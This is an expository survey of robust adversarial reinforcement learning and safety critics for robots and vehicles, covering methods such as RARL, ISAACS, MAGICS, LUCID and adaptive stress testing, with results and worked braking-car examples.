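A sensible limit on the adversary's disturbances doesn't guarantee useful training. Marquis and colleagues compared their adversary with random disturbances under the same limits, training four policies in each setting and flying each one 1,000 times in simulation. After 500 rounds of training, the aircraft trained against the adversary strayed from its path by 4.21 m on average, compared with 4.94 m for the one trained on random disturbances. After only 100 rounds, the aircraft trained against the adversary did worse, straying by 5.83 m compared with 4.76 m. Marquis and colleagues think its policy had probably not converged yet, because it had to learn to fly while the adversary was also learning.

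Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a machine is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. A walking robot, for example, has to place every step correctly to stay up, while an adversary can topple it with one good push. They warn that an adversary that is too strong biases the training data and can even make the policy less robust.

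When the two players take turns greedily improving against each other, even a very simple system can easily become unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) found this for *linear-quadratic* systems in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. In these systems, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and the disturbance, and the penalty grows with the squares of these quantities. Control theorists usually start with such systems because they are well understood.

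Suppose a controller multiplies a drone's deviation from its path by 0.8 at every step. If the adversary adds a push equal to 0.3 times the current deviation, the factor becomes 1.1. The system is then unstable, because the deviation grows by 10% per step and is 2.6 times as large after ten steps. Zhang and colleagues proposed other update rules with stability guarantees for linear-quadratic systems.

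Ma and colleagues saw three problems in their driving simulation. Some policies became too cautious, and others never recovered from early failures. In the third case, the adversary always used its maximum force, and the policy learned to handle that predictable disturbance but not others. The aircraft's adversary also stayed near its limits most of the time. A critic's training data from such adversaries would include failures under maximum force but few under weaker or changing disturbances.

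Ma and colleagues gave the adversary a bonus whenever it kept its disturbance below the limit, to make it less extreme. They combined this with a method in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version. The resulting policy never left the road, even against an adversary trained specifically to defeat it. But most of the adversarial methods they tried did worse than ordinary training in both driving performance and safety.

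### Training against a group of adversaries

Dong and colleagues train against a group of adversaries. A single adversary improves by small steps and can get stuck with a mediocre attack when a much better one exists. A group is more likely to have at least one member that finds a strong attack.

Dong and colleagues estimate how many adversaries a group needs if its members are drawn at random and then kept fixed. If each draw has a 5% chance of producing an adversary almost as harmful as the worst possible one, the chance that m draws all miss is 0.95ᵐ, so 59 draws are enough to include such an adversary with 95% probability. In practice nobody knows this chance for a given robot, so they train the members instead of drawing them once.

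The ROLAH algorithm first measures how much reward the main agent gets against each adversary and updates only the k most harmful adversaries. It then measures the rewards again and trains the main agent on trajectories from the k adversaries that are now most harmful.

Averaging over k adversaries also limits the damage from an unrealistic one. Suppose one of three adversaries removes all of the car's braking. An agent trained against this adversary alone would learn nothing about stopping, but with all three, the car can still stop in two thirds of the trajectories. Averaging limits the damage to a critic in the same way, although the remaining third would still teach it that safe states lead to failure.

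Dong and colleagues compared ROLAH with RARL and with RAP, an earlier method that trains against all adversaries in a group equally. Against newly trained adversaries, ROLAH scored 0.84 on the hopper, compared with 0.70 for RAP and 0.54 for RARL. In the same order, the scores were 0.52, 0.24 and 0.19 on the half-cheetah, and 0.68, 0.34 and 0.34 on the walker. In undisturbed tests on the walker, ROLAH and ordinary training scored almost the same.

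### Making the adversary more rational over time

Another remedy is to start with a weak opponent and let it improve. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, control how often the adversary chooses its best attack. Economists call a player who sometimes makes worse choices *boundedly rational*. The adversary chooses each push with a probability proportional to

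exp(−J/α)

J is the reward the main agent can expect after that push, and α is the temperature. Suppose one push leaves the agent with an expected reward of 2 and another with 1. The adversary chooses the more harmful push 52% of the time at α = 10, which is almost random, 73% of the time at α = 1, and almost always at α = 0.1.

Training starts at a high temperature, so the main agent can learn its task under nearly random pushes. The algorithm then lowers the temperature in small steps, keeping the agent's expected reward above a set threshold. By the end, the adversary is fully rational and the game is the same as in RARL.

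*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo, 2025) applied this to a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk to a target. The adversary is an obstacle that moves sideways to get in the robot's way. The test room contained a highly rational moving obstacle and two static ones that the robot had not met in training. The method's robustness score averaged 0.39 over ten training runs, compared with 0.13 for RARL. Robots trained with a static or randomly moving obstacle scored zero. The method can handle only one obstacle in front of the robot at a time.

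Such a curriculum moves the boundary in the critic's training data. Suppose the car's adversary starts by removing a random amount of braking between 0 and 1 m/s² at each step. This averages 0.5 m/s² over a stop and puts the boundary near 36 m. By the end of training, the adversary removes the full 1 m/s² and the boundary is at 40 m. A critic trained on all the trajectories would receive conflicting labels for states between 36 and 40 m, and its scores there would depend on how long each stage lasted.

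### Making force expensive

In plain RARL, force costs the adversary nothing, so it has no reason to use less than its full budget. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, change this with a method called CoDRA. Their adversary maximises a ratio:

total cost to the main agent / total squared force

Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it helps the adversary only if the main agent's cost more than quadruples. During training, the algorithm compares the relative growth of the cost and the denominator. The main agent's goal stays the same because its own actions have little effect on the denominator. Lee and Lee note that the ratio does not formally guarantee robustness.

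The researchers tested CoDRA on two balancing tasks, with 20 training runs per method. In the harder one, a cart balances two poles joined end to end, and an episode ends if the poles fall. The researchers replaced the adversary with a constant sideways force. At a force of 4, the poles fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA's policies and in 54% to 100% with those from five other methods, including RARL. At a force of 6, above the adversary's training limit of 5, they fell in 78% of episodes with CoDRA's policies and in 87% to 100% with the others.

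With a single pole, CoDRA had no advantage. Its average cost under the largest force was 34.1, compared with 28.5 for RARL and 28.8 for training without disturbance. In this task a fall doesn't end the episode and the controller recovers easily, so there was less harm to prevent by restraining the adversary.

To test whether the adversary has to learn, Lee and Lee also trained policies under a random sideways force. This beat the other comparison methods in most of the double-pole tests, but at a force of 2 its cost was still 2.54, compared with 0.62 for CoDRA. Random forces therefore provide some, but not all, of the benefit without the need to train an adversary.

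An adversary that is penalised for using force could be particularly useful for training a critic. A car 34 m from the wall at 20 m/s can just stop, and removing 0.12 m/s² of braking is enough to make it crash. At 39 m, the adversary has to remove 0.87 m/s². If force is penalised, the adversary can therefore cause crashes with the smallest penalty close to the true boundary of 33.3 m, where the critic most needs examples. The labels there are also less distorted, because a critic that wrongly learned that a crash is unavoidable from 34 m would misplace the boundary by less than a metre. Lee and Lee trained only policies, so nobody has yet shown that the ratio has this effect on a critic.

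### Holding back when the robot is already in danger

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which states the robot is in when the adversary pushes it, rather than how hard the adversary pushes. Many of the states recorded during ordinary adversarial training of a simulated walker showed the robot low, tilted and barely moving. The adversary kept attacking after the robot had lost its balance, and the policy learned little from these episodes.

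Their method, RACER, therefore makes the adversary hold back in risky states. For each robot, the researchers choose warning signs, such as a torso height below 1.2 for the walker. A risk score R(s) adds up how far the state is past each threshold, and the adversary's reward becomes

−(r + R(s))

where r is the main agent's reward. The adversary now loses reward whenever the robot is in danger, so it attacks mainly when the robot is stable. Wu and colleagues also tried the opposite, an adversary that attacks harder in risky states. On the walker, this made training much less stable and led to lower rewards.

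The second part of RACER concerns the main agent's reward critics, not safety critics. The underlying algorithm trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. Under attack, the two estimates can differ widely. If one is 100 and the other is 60, training uses 60, even if the true value is near 80. RACER adds a small penalty for the squared difference between the estimates, scaled by their average size, to keep them closer together. A pair of safety critics could have the same problem if a filter always used the more pessimistic estimate, since disagreement between them would then cause false-unsafe errors.

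Wu and colleagues tested each finished policy against a newly trained adversary. On the walker, RACER scored 300, compared with 258 for RARL and 254 for the method of Reddi and colleagues. On the half-cheetah, RACER scored 310, RARL 268, and Reddi's method 293. On the hopper, RACER scored 190 and RARL scored 153, but RACER's five training runs had a standard deviation of 191, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

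A policy learns nothing from a state where failure is unavoidable, because no action helps there, but a safety critic needs such states as examples. An adversary that holds back near danger produces fewer of them but gives the robot more chances to recover. The critic also needs these near misses to learn where the safe region begins. An engineer collecting trajectories for a critic might therefore let the adversary attack until the robot falls in some episodes and make it hold back in others.

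## Safety critics trained in a game against a worst-case disturbance

In RARL, the adversary tries to lower the main agent's reward, which may have little to do with safety. Related methods base the game on the safety margin instead. The agent tries to keep the margin high, a disturbance agent tries to push it below zero, and a critic learns how low the margin will fall when both play well.

### The Isaacs equation

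The value of this game satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who developed the theory at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max_a min_d V(s′) }

This is the reachability equation with a disturbance d added. As before, l(s) is the safety margin, a is the agent's action and s′ is the next state, which now also depends on d. The disturbance can take any value within fixed limits. V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as well as possible while the disturbance does as much harm as those limits allow.

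If the disturbance can push the braking car forward at up to 1 m/s², V is the distance to the wall minus v²/10. At 20 m/s, the hazard boundary is 40 m from the wall, so V is +2 m at 42 m and −2 m at 38 m.

Because min_d is inside max_a, the equation uses the worst disturbance for each possible action, as if the agent moved first and the disturbance agent saw the action before responding. For the braking car, this order makes no difference, because a forward push is the worst response to any amount of braking.

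In other problems the order of play matters a great deal. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) studies a simulated car whose steering can reverse at any moment. If the car knew before each turn which way the steering worked, it could compensate and drive around an obstacle. Under the Isaacs equation the car has to turn first, and the disturbance can then reverse the turn, so the best the car can do is drive straight. Nearly every state with the obstacle straight ahead then leads to a collision, even at a distance where an ordinary car could easily turn away.

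Choosing the disturbance in response to the driver's action gives it an advantage that real friction doesn't have, but this also covers cases where the disturbance happens to depend on the action, such as tyres that lose grip only under hard braking.

### How ISAACS trains three networks together

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, solve the equation approximately with three neural networks: a controller, a disturbance agent and a critic Q(s, a, d). The two policies play against each other in a simulator, and the critic learns from the recorded steps. Its training target is

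(1 − γ) l(s′) + γ min{ l(s′), Q(s′, a′, d′) }

Here a′ and d′ are the choices that the current controller and disturbance agent make in the next state. The formula uses these choices instead of a maximum over actions and a minimum over disturbances, because the controller is updated to raise Q and the disturbance agent is updated to lower it.

The accuracy of the critic's labels therefore depends on how well both players play. The critic can learn that a dangerous state is safe if the disturbance agent fails to find an effective attack, or that a safe state is dangerous if the controller fails to find an escape.

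Hsu and colleagues first train the controller without any disturbance, then train the disturbance agent against that fixed controller. During the joint training that follows, they update the disturbance agent and the critic several times for every controller update to keep the disturbance agent strong. The controller then faces an opponent that has had time to adapt to it, which matches the order of moves in the Isaacs equation.

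ISAACS also keeps a leaderboard of strong controllers and disturbance agents from earlier stages of training. Each episode draws its disturbance agent from the leaderboard, favouring those that win most often, so the controller can't specialise in beating a single opponent. ISAACS periodically adds the current controller and disturbance agent to the leaderboard, then plays every controller against every disturbance agent. If the leaderboard is full, it removes the worst of each.

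### Checking the critic against an exact solution

Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to solve the Isaacs equation on a grid. The car had to avoid five obstacles on a road 1.2 m wide, while the disturbance altered the rate of change of all five variables. The grid had 91 million cells and took up 0.7 GB, compared with 284 KB for the networks.

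The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4% when measured against the grid solution. Some of the false-unsafe errors may come from the controller, which failed against the true worst-case disturbance from 10.4% of the states where a perfect controller would have succeeded. A critic trained on this controller's actions would learn that such states are dangerous.

The learned disturbance agent also missed some failures. When the controller played against it, 12% of the states from which the controller failed against the true worst-case disturbance looked safe.

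The next test used 395 starting states from which the task policy would break a constraint but the learned controller could stay safe. A filter that relied on the sign of the critic's score kept the car safe in 94% of runs. Requiring a score of at least 0.05 raised this to 100%, but an engineer would have to find such a threshold by hand.

Instead of using the critic, two other filters simulated what would happen if the learned controller took over after the proposed action. The first simulated a match against the learned disturbance agent and kept the car safe in 99% of runs. The second computed a region containing every state the car could reach under any allowed disturbance over the next 50 steps (5 seconds). It allowed the action only if this region contained no failure states, and it kept the car safe in every run. This second filter is proven to keep the car safe for at least the length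 of the simulation, even if training went badly. But it needs the car's equations of motion, and it intervened more often than the first filter.

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) developed the simulated match into a filter for walking robots. The filter needs a simulator that runs faster than real time, but no explicit equations. A dangerous action can still look safe if the disturbance agent in the match is weak.

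### Training that provably settles down

When two networks learn against each other, training can cycle instead of converging. The controller learns to resist one attack, the disturbance agent switches to another, and the controller loses its resistance to the first. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a training method that provably converges under certain conditions.

MAGICS treats the critic as a third player, which moves before the controller and the disturbance agent. An ordinary critic update treats the two agents' policies as fixed, while the MAGICS update accounts for how both will change in response to the new critic. The disturbance agent has the highest learning rate, followed by the controller and then the critic. With an approximation that reduces the extra computation, a critic update takes about 1.8 times as long as an ordinary one in the type of algorithm that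 ISAACS uses.

Under the theorem, training that starts close enough to a *local equilibrium* converges to it with probability one. At a local equilibrium, no small change to the disturbance network does more harm, and no small change to the controller helps once the disturbance agent has responded. The proof assumes smooth functions, random errors that average out, learning rates that shrink on a suitable schedule, and a disturbance agent that learns fast enough compared with the controller.

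On a simulated pendulum, the MAGICS controller won 67% to 79% of its games against three disturbance agents. A controller trained with equal learning rates and an ordinary critic won 53% to 60%. When the disturbance agent learned faster but the critic was ordinary, the controller won only 36% to 41%, so faster learning by the disturbance agent was not enough by itself.

Wang and colleagues then tested the method on a real four-legged robot with 36 state variables. They trained one safety policy with MAGICS and another with ISAACS, in a simulator where the disturbance agent could pull the robot with a force of up to 50 newtons. On the real robot, they used each critic in a filter meant to prevent falls while a person tugged from different angles. The robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds with the MAGICS filter, although the pull peaked at more than 120 newtons, but fell with the ISAACS filter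 under a pull that peaked below 120 newtons.

This shows that a policy trained in simulation can withstand stronger forces than those used in training. The comparison between the two robots is less conclusive because they did not receive the same sequence of pulls, and a robot can resist a strong pull in one direction but fall from a weaker one in another.

### What a local solution leaves open

Training can converge before the disturbance agent has found the worst attack. Suppose a leftward pull topples a walking robot from some states, while a backward pull of the same strength topples it from many more. If the agent has learned to pull left, and turning the pull slightly makes it less effective, training can settle on the leftward pull. A critic trained on the resulting falls could then rate as safe some states from which a backward pull would topple the robot.

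The controller can get stuck in the same way. If it has learned to brake before an obstacle but not to steer around it, the critic can place the boundary too far from the obstacle. The two errors push the boundary in opposite directions, so an engineer can't tell from convergence alone whether the critic is too optimistic or too cautious.

The theorem also describes the point that training approaches, but not how accurate the critic is there. Training minimises the critic's average error over the recorded states, so a critic with a small average error can still give the wrong sign to states near the boundary. The theorem also does not show whether the force budget is realistic.

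### Using the critic as a barrier function

A filter that intervenes only at the last moment is especially sensitive to a misplaced boundary. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the critic to intervene earlier and more gently. A *control barrier function* is a score that is never negative inside a safe region, where the agent always has an action that stops the score from falling too fast. Engineers usually need explicit equations of motion to design one, and the resulting function often covers only some of the safe states.

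Oh and colleagues prove that the exact solution V of the Isaacs equation is already a barrier function, and that it covers the whole safe region. Their filter chooses the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

min_d Q(s, a, d) ≥ β(V(s))

The function β sets the minimum safety score required after one step, and β(V(s)) never exceeds the current score V(s). From any safe state, at least one action meets this requirement, because the best fallback action keeps the score at V(s) or higher under every allowed disturbance.

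Suppose β lets the score fall by at most a tenth per step. At 50 m and 20 m/s, with a disturbance of up to 1 m/s², the braking car has a score of 10 m. Coasting for 0.1 s could reduce the score to 7.6 m, so the filter applies braking of about 3.5 m/s², which keeps the score at 9 m. As the score shrinks, the required braking rises towards the full 6 m/s². A filter that simply switches to a fallback policy would not act until the distance to the wall had fallen almost to 40 m, and would then brake fully.

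Finding the worst disturbance for every candidate action would take too long on a moving robot, so another disturbance network supplies it. Oh and colleagues train this network against controllers saved during several training runs, because the filter may consider actions the final controller would never take. They prove only local robustness for the learned version, meaning that an action that passes the test against this network also passes against sufficiently similar ones.

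Oh and colleagues compared the filters on a simulated four-legged robot, with forces of up to 50 newtons applied anywhere on its torso. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% without a filter, 38% with a switching filter and 100% with the barrier filter. The switching filter alternated between the task and fallback policies, which often kept the robot from making progress. They also blame its late interventions, which left no room for errors in the learned critic.

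However, the disturbance network that attacked the robot in these trials was the same one that the barrier filter used to predict attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the filter would work against a different adversary.

### Disturbances inside a world model

All these games need a simulator with a defined disturbance, such as a force on the robot's torso. A world model learned from camera images has no such input. Seo and Bajcsy give the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg neatly or flip it over, depending on the amount of oil on the spatula, which the cameras can't measure.

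The world model does contain some information about the oil. If similar movements led to different results in the recordings, the model learns to predict a spread of outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, trains a disturbance agent to shift this prediction towards harmful outcomes. The agent is a network that takes features of the prediction and returns a change to the prediction's centre and width.

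LUCID could fix UNISafe's problem with hidden road conditions. A critic trained with LUCID can learn from a disturbance that selects the wet-road outcome at every step, rather than average over wet and dry roads.

But a disturbance agent with too much freedom can shift the latent state to one that the critic rates as dangerous even though it matches no real situation. In a simulated task with stacked blocks, a disturbance agent without enough restrictions made a block fall in a physically impossible way. Unlike the impossible predictions in UNISafe's rectangle example, which made a hazard look harmless, these make safe actions look dangerous, and the critic can end up treating almost everything as unsafe.

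### Keeping the disturbance plausible

LUCID therefore restricts the disturbance to plausible predictions, which must stay close to the original prediction and rarely produce an unfamiliar latent state.

LUCID measures closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which compares probability distributions. For two bell curves with the same width σ and centres a distance Δ apart, the KL is Δ²/(2σ²). For the same KL, the disturbance can therefore move a prediction further when the world model is less certain.

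Suppose the world model predicts that full braking will slow the car by 5 m/s², with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². A KL limit of 0.5 allows the mean to shift by one standard deviation, to 4 m/s². For a car at 20 m/s, this puts the boundary at 50 m, which is correct for a wet road. A limit of 2 allows a shift to 3 m/s² and moves the boundary to 66.7 m, even if no recorded road was that slippery.

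The closeness condition isn't enough because a world model can assign high probability to a latent state that matches nothing real. LUCID therefore trains another network to score how unusual each latent state is compared with the training data.

Seo and Bajcsy use conformal prediction to set the limits for both conditions. For the KL limit, they compare each prediction in the held-back recordings with the latent state that the encoder computes once the next image arrives, and calibrate on the largest difference in each trajectory. In their car experiments, a new trajectory from the same source has at least a 99% chance of staying within the limit at every step. They set the limit on unfamiliar states in the same way. As with UNISafe, calibration doesn't guarantee that the limits exclude every impossible prediction.

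### Training the critic and the disturbance

Checking every prediction in this set would be far too slow, so LUCID turns both limits into penalties. The disturbance agent learns to minimise

Q(z′, a′) + λ₁ [u(z′) − ε₁]₊ + λ₂ [KL − ε₂]₊

The first term is the critic's score after the disturbance, for the next latent state z′ and the controller's action a′. In the second term, u(z′) measures how unusual z′ is. The constants ε₁ and ε₂ are the calibrated limits, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties. The brackets [ ]₊ turn negative values into zero, so there is no penalty while the disturbance stays within the limits. Because the penalties are finite, the disturbance can still exceed a limit if the harm is large enough.

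The critic's training target is

(1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), Q(z′, a′) }

where ℓ(z) is the failure classifier's margin, as in the Latent Safety Filter. The only change is that z′ now comes from the disturbed prediction. Unlike the ISAACS critic, this one doesn't take the disturbance as an input, so the filter needs only the latent state and the proposed action while the robot is running.

During training, the controller learns to raise Q, and the disturbance agent is updated more often than the controller. LUCID stores the original predictions, so it can apply the latest disturbance agent to old states without rerunning the world model. A rollout ends when it reaches an unfamiliar latent state. LUCID also includes UNISafe's uncertainty penalty in the margin, which discourages the controller from exploiting the world model's errors.

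Seo and Bajcsy prove that an exact solution would never overestimate a policy's safety if the real transitions lie inside the set. The trained networks only approximate this solution.

### Results with known boundaries

Seo and Bajcsy first tested LUCID on a simulated car moving at 1 m/s towards a round obstacle, so that they could compute the true worst-case boundary on a grid. In one version the steering reversed at random, and in the other the car drifted by up to 0.3 m/s in each direction.

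The paper compares LUCID with three kinds of critic trained in the same world model. The nominal critic averages over the predicted outcomes. The worst-of-ten critic draws ten outcomes and uses the worst. The risk-sensitive critic averages over the worst 5% of outcomes. For each critic, the table shows the share of unsafe states it rated safe, the share of safe states it rated unsafe, and the share of 1,000 test drives that failed with its filter. Without a filter, half of these drives would have failed under the worst-case disturbance.

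| Disturbance | Critic | False-safe | False-unsafe | Failed drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed steering | Nominal | 13.0% | 0.6% | 11.4% |
| Reversed steering | Worst of ten | 2.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Reversed steering | Risk-sensitive | 9.5% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Reversed steering | LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Drift | Nominal | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Drift | Worst of ten | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
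| Drift | Risk-sensitive | 8.7% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Drift | LUCID | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

LUCID had the fewest failed drives in both versions. The worst-of-ten critic made fewer false-safe errors, where an unsafe state is judged safe, but it raised more false alarms, especially with drift. Its filter still failed more often than LUCID's, so the difference in failed drives probably comes from the quality of the escape actions.

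The calibrated limits strongly affected the boundary. In the drift version, halving the KL limit raised the false-safe rate from 6.6% to 27.1%, while doubling it raised the false-unsafe rate from 2.3% to 73.3%. The KL limit therefore acts like a force budget, except that LUCID sets it from recordings. Without the check for unfamiliar states, the false-unsafe rate was 75.9%.

### Results with blocks and eggs

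In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second block slid onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied from run to run, and the robot could not observe them. One task policy failed in 54% of runs both without a filter and with the nominal filter. With LUCID, it failed in 19%, and its success rate rose from 44% to 73%. When Seo and Bajcsy removed the check for unfamiliar states, the policy failed in 43% of runs and never succeeded.

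They also replayed 100 successful demonstrations, each under 20 different physical settings. With LUCID, 77 of the demonstrations avoided failure under all 20 settings, compared with 11 under the nominal filter. But the success rate was only 34% with LUCID, against 33% without a filter. More than half of the replays with LUCID ended in neither success nor failure.

LUCID also helped when the physics never varied. The first task policy failed in 18% of runs with LUCID, compared with 39% with the nominal filter. The world model was uncertain even with fixed physics, because small differences in a block's position can be invisible to the cameras but still change the outcome.

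For the egg task, the researchers recorded 900 trajectories of a person controlling a real robot arm, and labelled the frames in which the egg fell or flipped. They varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. They then replayed 20 successful and 30 failed trajectories on all three surfaces with a filter running. LUCID failed less often than the nominal filter on every surface. Seo and Bajcsy report that LUCID reduced the failure rate in their filtering experiments on the real robot from 44% to 13%.

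The disturbance agent can also help choose between actions. In another experiment, the robot's policy proposed eight short action sequences, the world model predicted the result of each one under the learned disturbance, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted result. This raised the success rate from 35% to 70%.

Like the earlier latent filters, LUCID depends on what the recordings contain, because its disturbance agent can't recover outcomes that the world model never learned to represent. Seo and Bajcsy also note that the calibration guarantee may weaken during training, because the disturbance leads the world model away from the kind of trajectories they used to set the limits.

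### Worst-case and random disturbances

One objection to all these critics is that real disturbances are not chosen to cause a crash. Suppose the road reduces the car's braking by a random amount between 0 and 1 m/s², drawn independently every 0.1 s. At 20 m/s, the worst-case boundary is 40 m. But the random amounts largely average out, so the car needs about 36.4 m to stop on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 m. From 38 m, it would crash less than once in 10,000 stops. To crash from just under 40 m, it would have to lose almost the maximum amount of braking about 40 times in a row.

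A probabilistic critic would rate 38 m as safe for most purposes. It replaces the worst disturbance with an average:

P(s) = max_a average over d of P(s′)

P is zero in the failure set, and elsewhere it is the probability of never failing if the agent acts as well as possible. The engineer chooses an acceptable risk and draws the boundary at, say, P = 0.99. With P, a large safety margin in one outcome can't make up for a crash in another, as it can with the nominal critic, which averages the margin.

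The car with reversing steering shows how far apart the two boundaries can be. In the worst case, it can't turn away from an obstacle ahead. If the steering reverses at random, the car can keep turning until it happens to point clear of the obstacle, then drive straight. This would usually work from 2 m away, but a worst-case critic rates that state as unsafe. The false-safe rates in the table above use this worst-case definition, so some of the nominal critic's errors are in states where random disturbances would be unlikely to cause a crash.

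One reason to design for the worst case is that an engineer may know little about the probabilities. Suppose the car loses between 0 and 1 m/s² of braking, as before, but the amount stays the same for the whole stop, as it would with luggage or a wet road. From 38 m, the car now crashes whenever it loses more than 0.74 m/s², which happens 26% of the time. At any single moment, the disturbance has the same distribution as in the first example. A probabilistic critic that wrongly assumed disturbances were independent from moment to moment would put the risk below one in 10,000. The worst-case boundary is 40 m in both examples, because it depends only on the largest possible loss.

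Small probabilities also add up over many stops. If the risk of a crash were one in 10,000 per stop, a fleet of cars that made a million such stops a day would average 100 crashes a day.

Training on random disturbances can also leave a controller unprepared for rare combinations. When Hsu and colleagues tested their race car against worst-case disturbances, a controller trained on random disturbances became unsafe much faster than the ISAACS controller as the disturbances grew. That test favours worst-case training by design. The block experiment is fairer because the physical properties varied at random and stayed fixed during each run. LUCID's worst-case critic still reduced failures in that experiment, and it also raised the success rate when used with the task policies.

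## Searching for the states and disturbance sequences that break a fixed policy

In the adversarial games described so far, the main agent keeps learning while a disturbance agent attacks it. After training, an engineer can freeze the policy and search for starting states, disturbance sequences, or combinations of the two that still make it fail. Because the policy no longer changes, every failure found comes from the version that the machine will run. These failures suit the failure-probability critic, whose scores depend on the policy.

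### The most probable failure

A search for any failure at all will return some that are of little use. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, causing a collision we could not avoid. Their method, adaptive stress testing or AST, looks for the most probable failure instead. It searches for the disturbances x₀, x₁, …, x_T that maximise

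p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T | s_T)

among all sequences that end in a failure. Here p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s, under a model that engineers build from data or expert knowledge.

A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances and receives a reward of log p(x | s) at each step. These rewards sum to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so more probable sequences score higher. At the end, the agent receives a fixed bonus if the policy failed and −d if it didn't, where d measures how far the episode stayed from a failure. If the gap between the bonus and −d is large enough, every failure has a higher total reward than any safe episode, and likelihood only affects how failures rank against each other.

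Suppose the braking car is 35 m from the wall at 20 m/s and would stop 1.7 m short of it if undisturbed. Every 0.1 s, its braking is disturbed by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The car crashes if it loses all braking for a single step, or if it loses 0.29 m/s² of braking throughout the stop. Over the same 35 steps, the small steady loss is about 15 million times as probable, so AST would score it higher. With normally distributed noise, the most probable failure is the one with the smallest total squared disturbance, the same sum CoDRA uses to measure force.

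The rewards are hard to balance. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that an agent rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never find a failure. The distance d normally guides the agent towards a failure, but some problems have no obvious distance to use. Their version uses Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm that found failures without d in a simulated pedestrian crossing.

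Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, with probabilities from a model based on US radar data. AST searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. In the other 82, a near collision may have been impossible, or AST may have missed it.

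The results also depend on the probability model. Some of the near collisions began with a sudden climb or descent towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues note that these manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive early traffic alerts that the simulator leaves out.

The first version of AST used tree search, which builds sequences step by step and concentrates on promising branches. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable than those tree search found, and it found them more efficiently.

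### Stress testing a commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied AST to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 episodes with random errors, but it collided in 94.6% of 300 episodes with errors chosen by AST.

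However, AST's collisions all followed a similar pattern. Only a leftward error was necessary for a collision, but AST added a rightward error just before it. A critic trained on these episodes could learn to treat a rightward error as a warning sign, even though that error is an artifact of the generator.

Warner and colleagues also trained a diffusion model to produce sequences of errors, repeatedly keeping the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle and retraining on those. Its sequences caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but these collisions were more varied and much more probable under the noise model.

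AST's own settings involve a similar trade-off. When the researchers raised the penalty for an episode without a collision from 1,000 to 10,000, the share of collisions during training rose from 72% to 96%. But the average log-probability fell from about −2,100 to −5,400, so the extra collisions relied on less realistic errors.

Of the diffusion model's nine collisions, four became unavoidable because the truck physically couldn't brake hard enough. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner, since braking within the truck's limits could have prevented them. A crash under a fixed policy therefore doesn't prove that it was unavoidable from the states before it. A failure-probability critic can learn from all nine collisions, but a reachability critic also needs to learn that five were avoidable, and the recorded crashes don't include the braking that could have prevented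 them.

### What random testing misses

A study of walking robots compared search with random tests and with human attackers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, first attacked a simple walking policy for a simulated four-legged robot, using horizontal pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis. They tried four standard tests:

- a constant push in a random direction
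- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- pushes at full strength in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- a single short impact

None of these made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same force limits made it fall every time.

The researchers then asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the robot with a joystick, which controlled the pushes and some of the walking commands. Each had five minutes, and only three succeeded. Their attacks took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary restricted to a similar speed and a similar view of the robot.

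The second target was a much more robust policy that had helped a team win an underground robotics competition. The adversary could change the walking commands, add an error of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. No single kind of attack worked within these limits, but any two together did. Random tests that vary one factor at a time would miss such failures.

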